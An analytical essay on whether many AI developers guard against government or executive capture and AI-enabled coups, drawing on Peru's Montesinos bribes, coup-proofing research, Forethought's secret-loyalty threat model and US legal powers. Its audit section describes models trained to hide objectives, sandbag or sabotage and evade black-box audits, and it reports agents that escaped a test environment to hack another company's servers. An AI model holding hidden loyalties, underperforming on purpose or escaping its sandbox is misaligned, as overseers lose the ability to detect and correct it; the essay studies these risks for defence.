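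The biggest difference between capturing newspapers and capturing AI developers is what the captor gains. A politician who buys one newspaper out of ten gains almost nothing if the other nine print the story, whereas someone who captures one AI developer out of ten gains a working model, which may be very useful even if nine others exist. The newspaper case is therefore evidence only about captors who need to control every company. A free AI company also doesn't automatically expose a captured one the way a free newspaper exposes a corrupt minister, because it would first have to find out about the capture.

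In the model, the government also pays each outlet separately, so additional outlets make capture more expensive. A government that can issue orders suffers the political damage of an order only once, and extending the order from three companies to ten may add little to that damage.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service for President Fujimori, bribed judges, legislators and the owners of television channels at the same time. He had them sign contracts and filmed many of them taking the money. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the prices he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

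Bribing legislators was cheap. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos bribed twelve opposition members to change parties and paid five others to stay in theirs and inform on their colleagues. Most received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and the majority cost him less than $300,000 a month in total. Judges mostly received $5,000 to $10,000 a month, and three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. McMillan and Zoido guessed that bribes to judges totaled $250,000 a month.

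Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million of this. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a contract that let him review each day's news before it aired, and Channel 5 received a similar sum.

McMillan and Zoido explained the difference in the same terms as Besley and Prat. Montesinos needed only 17 of the 69 opposition members, and more were for sale than he wanted, so he could turn to another if one asked for too much. He also bought a couple more than he needed so that no single member could hold up the government by threatening to leave. He could not replace one widely watched channel with another in this way. Any one of them could do great damage alone, however many of the others he had bought, so the owners charged more.

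So Peru shows that having more targets can make capture easier or harder. Montesinos would have found his ten votes more easily if Congress had contained another hundred corruptible members, but another five popular television channels to bribe would have cost him a fortune. A captor who needs only one AI developer is like Montesinos buying votes in Congress, and benefits from having more to choose from.

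Another explanation for the prices is that channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubted that this was the full explanation, because the channels were deep in debt and their owners needed money. They thought television was also worth more to Montesinos because only television could reach nearly everyone in Peru at once, and people are more willing to protest if they know that many others have seen the same evidence.

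Montesinos left only Channel N unbribed. This cable station had just tens of thousands of viewers, and most Peruvians could not afford its fee. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898. Montesinos may have thought the station too small to bother with, or the family might have refused a bribe. On September 14, 2000, an opposition congressman named Fernando Olivera showed the press a stolen videotape of Montesinos paying another congressman to switch sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and the bribed channels eventually followed. The government collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

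This case strongly supports having many developers, since one small holdout undid a capture that had cost millions of dollars a month. But the holdout's independence was not enough by itself. Channel N was on the air before the tape appeared, and had broadcast an opposition candidate's press conference that every other channel ignored, with no effect. It brought down the government only after someone stole proof from Montesinos's own collection. By then the bribed channels had already helped Fujimori through an election that many observers considered rigged. A country can recover from two years of captured television. Whether it could recover from two years of captured AI, or even two weeks, depends on how much the captor could do in that time.

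Channel N stood apart because its owner had money and a reputation to protect, and neither had much to do with how many other channels there were. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, lacked such protection. His channel broadcast reports about torture by the intelligence service and about Montesinos's income, and he later told a reporter that he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 the Interior Ministry took away his Peruvian citizenship, which by law he needed to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Taking over this one channel brought the government street protests, a condemnation from the US House of Representatives and a case in an international human rights court. But the citizenship rule gave the government power over the owner that more competition among channels would not have reduced, and an AI license could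 give a government the same kind of power.

The comparison with AI also breaks down because a small developer may have a weaker model. Channel N could broadcast the tape as well and as convincingly as a channel fifty times its size. A small AI developer with a weaker model might be unable to detect what a stronger one was doing, or to do anything about it. Whether a rival can act as a check therefore depends partly on the capability gap.

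### Rival armies

Rulers who fear a coup often deliberately avoid leaving all the power in one organization, as supporters of having many AI developers recommend for AI. They set up a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia alongside the regular army, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin, who has studied counterbalancing for a decade, explained in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* (2020) that it is crucial for the extra forces to report to the government separately from the military chain of command.

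Earlier research had concentrated on rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so it could not show whether the extra forces had saved them. To avoid this flaw, De Bruin collected data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. Her main result, summarized in *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), is that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance.

Members of a presidential guard seem to resist coups because they fear that a new regime would disband them or treat them as a threat. De Bruin closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that this kind of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. An AI company might have a similar motive to resist, since someone who seized power with a competitor's model would be unlikely to leave the company alone.

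But counterbalancing does not stop people from attempting coups. De Bruin found that attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, apparently because army officers resented losing money and status to it. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Emily VanMeter's review of De Bruin's book, attempts rose after rulers created militias or intelligence services. There was no statistically significant rise after they created presidential guards or militarized police.

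The total risk of losing power is the chance of a coup attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, and these can move in opposite directions. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers for the rest, that a new armed force lowers the chance of success from 50 to 30 percent but raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 4 to 6 percent. The yearly risk of a successful coup falls only from 2 to 1.8 percent, while attempts become 50 percent more common. Coup attempts can be very bloody, and De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. VanMeter's review mentions the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless and another in 1965 led to war.

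The rise in attempts may also occur because rulers who sense a coup coming have good reason to create a new guard, and then face the coup anyway. De Bruin acknowledged that her data could not rule this out. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible, because it finds that dictators moderately increase their counterbalancing after surviving a failed coup. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* is less encouraging about the benefits. Albrecht studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that a leader's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant even in autocracies that had taken precautions against one. Those precautions include more than rival forces, so this doesn't directly contradict De Bruin, but it should lower confidence that splitting up power works everywhere.

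None of this applies easily to AI companies. A presidential guard has weapons, barracks near the palace and orders to use force against a coup, whereas Google has no troops and no right to enter Anthropic's data centers. If a captured developer tried to seize power, its rivals could warn the public, help the authorities or strengthen their own defenses, but someone else would have to do any fighting. The resentment that De Bruin describes also has no obvious counterpart, except perhaps if the head of a leading company saw competitors catching up and decided to act while the lead lasted.

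De Bruin notes that the countries she studied have weaker norms against coups than the United States does. She also studied only traditional coups, in which soldiers or other insiders overthrow the ruler. She excluded self-coups, in which the ruler seizes powers that the law forbids, as Fujimori did in 1992. Rival forces may help a president against a disloyal general, and by analogy rival developers may help against a company's disloyal chief executive. But the guards and police in her data answered to the ruler, and when the ruler breaks the law, a second force under his command may give him more people to help him do it.

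## How control of one developer could become a coup

Someone who captures an AI company gains model weights and computers, but no army. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, starts with coups that don't involve AI in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a military coup as an attempt to change what soldiers expect of one another. Few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues, so most will side with whoever seems to be winning. The plotters take over a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tiny force can succeed this way. According to Forethought, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup.

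An executive coup, or self-coup, is usually slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nothing restrains the presidency. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. He considers mature democracies well protected against military coups but much less so against executive ones.

Both kinds of coup depend on many people cooperating. In 1973 the two most senior officials at the US Justice Department left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate prosecutor. A third official carried it out, but the scandal badly damaged Nixon. Forethought's central claim is that sufficiently advanced AI could make such cooperation unnecessary, and its report identifies three risk factors.

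### Loyal workers, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state who commands the armed forces can reasonably ask that military robots obey presidential orders. If the manufacturer trains them to follow both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority when they conflict, the president might be able to order them to surround the legislature, an order human soldiers would probably refuse. This requires an army that has deployed many robots and drones that can fully replace soldiers. No one would need to capture a developer, since the government could specify this loyalty when it buys the robots. For the chief executive of an AI company, open loyalty is useful mainly inside the company, where AI systems that obey the executive could replace engineers who might object.

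The second is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Forethought worries most about executives doing this. Once AI does the work of building new AI, an executive could tell the current models to make the next ones secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on. The armed forces might eventually buy systems descended from those models, which would behave normally until the executive gave an order. For this to work, AI must do nearly all of the research with little human supervision, the loyalty must survive every security test, and the armed forces must rely on the resulting systems. In April 2025, Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

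Exclusive access, the third factor, means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. If those systems were far better than human experts at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign, these people would have a large advantage over everyone else. They could also use the AI to bring about the other two risk factors, for instance by asking it which military systems would obey an illegal order.

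| Path to state power | What the AI must be able to do | What must already be in use | Who is best placed to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly loyal military AI | Replace soldiers | Autonomous forces that put one leader's orders first | Head of state |
| Secretly loyal military AI | Build its own successors and deceive the people testing them | Autonomous forces derived from the captured developer's models | Company executive |
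| Hacking military AI | Break into many systems at once, faster than defenders can repair them | Autonomous forces | Anyone with exclusive access |
| Secret build-up of weapons | Design and manufacture weapons without human workers | Highly automated factories, but no military AI | Head of state, general, or executive with a near-monopoly |
| Help with a conventional or executive coup | Outdo human experts at strategy, persuasion and law | Very little, though wide use in government would help | Head of state or senior officers |

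A company executive would have more to do before staging a coup than a president would. Three of the five paths require the state to have already deployed autonomous weapons, and the fourth requires an industrial base that would be hard to hide. A president who gained control of a developer could use its models for the fifth path immediately. Governments have several legal ways to gain that control.

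### What a second developer changes

Forethought gives two reasons why a single frontier project would be more dangerous than a few. If the project had a large enough lead, nobody outside it would know enough to audit its systems for secret loyalties. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier.

Commercial pressure is a third reason. A company with close rivals loses customers if it keeps its best model to itself, whereas a sole developer can go on selling an older one because its customers have nothing better to compare it with. Each public release narrows the gap between what the company's leaders can use and what everyone else can, even if the public version has more restrictions. Customers can also leave a company whose model plainly favors its owner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that one deployed frontier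 model consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Competition can punish favoritism or a secret loyalty only after someone discovers it.

Competition shortens the delay before a model's release but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still had not released it when Forethought published its report in April 2025, although Google and Anthropic were close behind. Anthropic also had close rivals when it held back the model behind Project Glasswing.

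A second developer also does little to reduce the concentration of power within each company. Even if three companies are equally capable, each chief executive could demand an unrestricted, unmonitored copy of the company's newest model on the grounds that it saves time. This is a large part of why Forethought still sees a serious risk with several comparable companies. The companies also might not stay comparable if AI research suddenly accelerated at one of them.

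If Singh is right about coups, splitting military purchases among suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. In the earlier example, the drones from the two uncaptured suppliers would stop a plotter only if they, or the officers in charge of them, acted. Davidson thought secret control of 10 percent of a force could be enough if the other 90 percent had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots must stay out of political disputes would therefore help a plotter with a loyal minority, even though it sounds sensible.

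The suppliers may also be less independent of each other than they look. Forethought points out that many defense contractors might design their weapons with the leading developer's models because they could not otherwise compete. A defense ministry that buys from five manufacturers could then still depend on one AI company.

### Whether auditors can find a hidden objective

Outside experts are a safeguard only if audits can find what a developer has hidden. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a flaw and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, looks for it. In an influential game published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to pursue high scores from the system that graded its answers and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,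 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter on AI policy, the successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only put questions to the model, which is all that most outside auditors can do.

Human auditors can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer the second time, so researchers have begun to use AI auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent solved Marks and colleagues' game in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. The rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. They had used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the results.

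Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Their AI auditor investigated each model, made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time when it could only talk to the model and 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the models with the most effective training against confession, its average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably have done better. But the researchers had added each behavior with brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a loyalty that developed throughout a model's training.

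*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to a coup. It studied small open models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. Five kinds of conversational test never exposed the loyalty when the auditors did not know which politician to ask about. When they did know, the tests' success rates on the three main models ranged from 0 to 17 percent.

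Those percentages are for single attempts, and repeated attempts are more likely to succeed. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, 30 attempts have a 96 percent chance of exposing the loyalty at least once. The list of people who might benefit from a coup is also fairly short, and an auditor could work through it, starting with the company's chief executive and the president. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for when they checked each apparent success by hand. A real auditor would have to separate real evidence from false alarms without that knowledge. In three other versions of the model, knowing the politician's name raised the best success rate to only 3 percent, or left it at zero. Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model, although it became less precise when suspicious examples were a small share of the data.

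Someone who seized control of a developer might also want its models to hide how capable they are. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests "sandbagging". In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors with limited time classified only one of five models correctly, or two of five when they could train the models. The underperformance was easier to remove than to detect, because training a model on one correct example of a task brought out the hidden ability.

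Auditors have done best against models that don't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher with an automated auditor had two hours to examine five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company's work. The researcher identified all five correctly. The automated auditor alone flagged only the most blatant saboteur, because a summary of thousands of conversations obscured the evidence against the other two. Careful human reading therefore still makes a difference, but an agency with few experts can do only a limited amount of it.

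The results of several of these tests depended heavily on what the auditors could examine, and having more developers does not give auditors more access. OpenAI employs people who could audit Anthropic's models, but they have no right to see Anthropic's training data. A law or contract would have to give outsiders access, and a license could require it. Rival developers supply both people who understand frontier models and strong AI systems that the suspect company did not build. If there were only one developer, a license could open its files to auditors, but there might be nobody independent who could make sense of them.

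### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2026

A company's employees may notice a problem long before any auditor does, and they can refuse to help, warn others or leave. Two public episodes at OpenAI have tested what its staff can do, though neither involved a coup.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised every one of them a job, according to the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal, said he regretted it and also signed. Investors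 were also trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft, the largest of them, had signaled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Altman returned within a week, with a mostly new board.

The board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but it could not use that power once 97 percent of the staff were ready to leave. The employees may well have been right that the directors had made a mistake, and nobody has shown that Altman was trying to capture anything. But their ability to leave strengthened him against the board that was supposed to supervise him. A popular executive who intended to misuse the company's models could benefit in the same way.

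The second test was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which the Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026. According to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not explain what information was involved.

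The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, dated October 8 and sent to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

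Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Any company that guards dangerous models needs rules against leaks and the power to dismiss people who break them. But an executive with something to hide could use the same rules to dismiss anyone who might tell an outside investigator. It would help if someone other than management, such as an independent board committee or a regulator, could review dismissals of safety staff and see the evidence.

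Having fewer employers probably makes dissent riskier, which may deter some employees from reporting their boss. Suppose each rival developer independently has a 50 percent chance of being willing to hire a researcher dismissed by another company. The researcher's chance of getting at least one offer is 99.8 percent with nine rivals, 75 percent with two and zero with none. The real figures would be closer together, since every developer wants discreet employees and the same accusation might put them all off. A safety researcher can also work for a university, a government or METR, but those jobs seldom come with the same pay or access to frontier models.

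However, a threat to leave works only if the company needs the people making it. OpenAI could not have replaced 747 employees in 2023, but it could do without three in 2026. Someone who had taken control of a developer might want the most suspicious employees to leave, since they would no longer see what was happening inside. And if AI took over most of the research, as two of Forethought's risk factors assume, even a mass resignation might not stop the work, so the number of rival employers would matter much less by the time an AI-enabled coup became possible.

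### Whether the capabilities and the robots arrive together

Skeptics can object that these paths need several things at once. Forethought says that all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies deploying it. If an army buys autonomous weapons before AI can automate research, humans will still be building the models and may notice that something is wrong. If the capable AI comes first, an executive might control it but have no autonomous weapons for it to command.

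AI has improved a great deal since the report came out, but in 2026 Banerjee and Aarne still judged in *AI Integrity* that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme flexibly on someone's behalf. They thought models might gain these abilities soon. They considered it already feasible to carry out a cruder attack, in which a hidden trigger sets off a fixed harmful behavior. Such an attack could do serious damage, but an executive who wanted to run a country would need a much more adaptable model.

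Government adoption of AI is well under way, at least in offices. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures are weak evidence for the paths to a coup that involve the military, because the contracts cover work such as intelligence analysis and logistics, and an army can use AI for all of its paperwork while people still control all of its weapons.

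Forethought responds that the capabilities and the deployments are connected. If AI speeds up military research, each country will fear falling behind its rivals and have a strong reason to deploy new weapons before testing them thoroughly. A war would make this worse. Even a long delay between the capabilities and their deployment would not rule out a secret loyalty, because the loyalty could enter a company's internal models years before any army bought their successors. But it would then have to survive years of new models and improving audits, so a delay would somewhat favor the defenders.

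The skeptical reply is more convincing for a developer's chief executive who needs a robot army than for a president who wants to weaken the courts, watch opponents and win every election. The president already commands the police and the civil service, and could gain a good deal from AI that is merely better than the opposition's.

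## How a government can take control of an AI company

A president who wants to use an AI company's models can usually get them by signing a contract. If the company refuses, the government can apply pressure in several ways, and taking ownership is the most drastic and the hardest. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States would move in stages. Officials would first demand information about new models, then set conditions on their release, then build the models into military and intelligence work. The government would seriously consider a takeover only if those measures failed or a crisis struck, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a dangerous new capability that officials learned about too late.

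| Step | What the government gains | Main legal tools | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Knowledge of models, tests and computing clusters | Defense Production Act | No say in the company's decisions |
| Conditions on release | Influence over who gets a model, and when | Export controls, voluntary reviews | No general power over releases inside the country |
| Defense work | Priority access, and leverage as a customer | Defense Production Act, contracts, exclusion of suppliers | The company has other customers |
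| Shares | Votes, vetoes or money | Negotiated purchase, conversion of grants | The owners must agree |
| Compulsory acquisition | Ownership | A new act of Congress | Compensation, and staff who can leave |

### Reports, releases and defense work

In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950, to order developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests and large computing clusters. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the reports. President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Such reports show officials which company is ahead, and therefore which is most worth controlling, but give them no power over it.

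No statute gives the government a general power to approve or forbid the release of AI models. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review but does not require them to (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). But the Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to their models. If companies think it unwise to refuse, the voluntary review is close to licensing in practice.

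Export controls are compulsory. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends advanced technology abroad or shares it with a foreign citizen working in the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Export law does not stop an American company from selling to American customers, and it generally exempts technology that anyone can already download. But frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and sell worldwide, so a hostile official could do them a lot of damage. Officials can also ask for something in return for a license. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government already takes a cut of some of Nvidia's chip sales.

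For defense work, the most important part of the Defense Production Act is Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it lets the president require businesses to accept federal contracts and give them priority when national defense calls for it. If the Pentagon orders enough capacity to run a company's commercial model on a military network, the company has to serve the Pentagon before its other customers, and the Pentagon pays. An order for a version without safeguards would be harder to enforce, because Commerce Department regulations generally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Lawyers could argue for months about whether a retrained model is a new product.

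The act drew attention in February 2026 because of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). In September, experts were still warning that nobody had tested the act against a frontier model (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

The act is also temporary. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but by the middle of that month Phillips gave the deadline as December. A House bill would renew the act for five years and add conditions that could limit when a president may use Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each renewal gives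 Congress a chance to narrow the act, but *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the meaning of "national defense" to subsidize industries they favor.

The government can also exclude a company from federal contracts as a security risk. The direct loss may be small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $47 billion by May 2026, so losing the full $200 million in one year would have cut its revenue by about 0.4 percent. The threat is more serious if the exclusion also covers the government's contractors, or if private customers fear that officials will punish them for using the company's models.

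### Shares and compulsory purchase

The size of a government's stake in a company doesn't reliably show how much control the government has. The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its "golden share" in U.S. Steel pays no dividends, but the administration used it to keep an Illinois plant open, and it lets the president veto several other major decisions.

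A company normally has to agree before the government can take a stake in it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) explains that the administration has often taken shares in exchange for federal money that originally came without ownership terms. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that by June 2026 the government held stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies. Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and private investors, so they have less reason to agree to such a deal. In June the Miami Herald reported that it was still unclear how the government would acquire their shares.

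If the owners refuse to sell, the government needs authority from Congress to force them. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and Congress would have to appropriate the money for such a purchase. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to possible nationalization of superintelligent AI, but the Cairo Review describes this as an early sign of contingency planning. The government would own the company's property, including the weights and the computers, but the researchers could resign the next day, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

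### The steel mills in 1952

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike at most of the country's mills. On April 8, hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman informed Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

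The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Two statutes at the time, one of them the Defense Production Act, let a president take property, but the administration had not followed their procedures, which it considered too slow for the crisis. Truman returned the mills immediately, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

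A year later Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property expire, which weakens a president's legal case for seizing an AI company. In a separate opinion in the steel case that later courts have relied on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. A priority order under Title I would start in the strongest position, while a seizure by decree would start in a much weaker one because Congress once granted the necessary power and then let it expire.

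The number of steel companies did little to protect them from seizure. A single order covered dozens of companies, and a dispute with one union threatened nearly all of the industry's output because that union represented most of the workers. The companies got their mills back because the Court was independent and Truman obeyed it, and an industry of only three companies could have won the same ruling with the same legal argument.

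### Atomic energy in 1946 and 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than Truman did with steel, and it survived. It moved the wartime bomb project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned all the country's fissionable material and almost all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about making one was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. Companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington.

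Congress could take control of atomic energy fairly easily because there was no private atomic industry, though licensing wasn't the reason for that. The government had paid for the research and built the plants, so it had almost nobody to compensate and few opponents with property to defend in court. AI is in the opposite position, since private investors own the leading companies and millions of customers already use their products.

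*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* offers another reason to doubt the comparison. If advanced AI turns out to be a general input, which thousands of organizations combine with their own tools to make different products, a government can keep its military uses of AI secret without controlling the whole AI industry. The essay argues that most military technologies are like this. An army can hide a missile's design, for example, without owning every company that makes computer chips.

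The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors with a license from the commission. In this case licensing increased the number of private owners, and dozens of utilities eventually ran nuclear plants. But the state kept strong control over them. It owned the nuclear fuel until 1964 and leased it to the operators. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the act also lets the regulator suspend licenses, take back fuel and order a plant to operate, with compensation for the owner. This power covers every licensed plant, so adding more utilities didn't weaken it. The utilities have some protection because the president can't make this declaration alone. An AI licensing law could include a similar emergency power, and who can trigger it would then matter more than how many developers hold licenses.

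### Whether fewer developers are easier to direct

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought give the best reason to think the number of developers matters. They expect a government to work more closely with each AI project if there are fewer projects, because its attention is limited and there is only one president. The projects would also gain access to other state resources, and the government and the developers would become less independent of each other.

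Suppose the White House employs twelve people who understand frontier AI well enough to argue with a developer's engineers. If there are three developers, it can assign four people to each and follow the companies' decisions from day to day. If there are twelve developers, it can assign only one person to each, and that person will mostly see what the company chooses to show.

With fewer developers, a government might also have fewer deals to negotiate. Each developer needs its own contract and security arrangements, and officials can finish three deals sooner than twelve. But this advantage looks small for the number of developers that licensing could plausibly leave. In June 2026 Trump planned to discuss public stakes in AI with "12 or 15 executives" at one meeting, according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

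In some negotiations, a government is better off with more companies to choose from. If ten developers can supply a good enough model for military planning, the Pentagon can give the contract to whichever accepts its terms, but if only two can, each has a stronger bargaining position. Having fewer companies doesn't make nationalization cheaper, because the owners of three companies worth $1 trillion each are due as much compensation as the owners of thirty companies worth $100 billion each.

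Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a government can be heavily involved in AI development without a single project, by using defense contracts and partnerships with several companies. Their point about attention is therefore a stronger reason to fear soft nationalization than outright seizure.

### Clouds and chips

Many AI developers rent computers from a few cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and most depend on Nvidia's chips. A government can therefore put pressure on many developers through a few suppliers. In the earlier example, ten developers that were each 80 percent likely to give in to the government had an 11 percent chance of all giving in. Suppose instead that all ten rent from the same three cloud companies, that each cloud company is 80 percent likely to give in, and that no developer can keep working without its supplier. The government would then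 have a 51 percent chance of succeeding against all ten, the same as if there were only three developers.

Title I of the Defense Production Act also covers the allocation of scarce materials and services, which might let a president direct chips or computing power toward cooperative developers. Cloud companies can also act without an order. The Cairo Review calls them possible "quasi-regulators" because Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before the government temporarily restricted access to the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop AI, so when they warn officials about a dangerous model, it may belong to a competitor.

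A government that controls a developer's suppliers can more easily stop the developer than make use of it. A cloud company can shut off a customer's computers in minutes, but it doesn't have the customer's researchers, and the customer can make its weights harder to copy by encrypting them. Chip controls work more slowly, because a ban on new sales leaves existing data centers running. Neither method stops someone from running published weights on their own machines. Google would also be harder to pressure through its suppliers, because it designs its own chips and owns its data centers.

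A license that cut the number of developers from ten to three would do little to make state control easier if all ten already depended on the same three cloud companies. Someone who fears state control might do better to encourage more suppliers, or to ban suppliers from cutting off a customer at an official's private request.

### How China directs companies it does not own

Most of China's leading AI developers are private, and the Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach to them as "state steering." Officials register AI services, review companies' cybersecurity, buy from them, influence who gets computing power, and give informal guidance that companies would be unwise to ignore. The state can also gain influence through a very small stake. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got the right to appoint one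 of the subsidiary's three directors.

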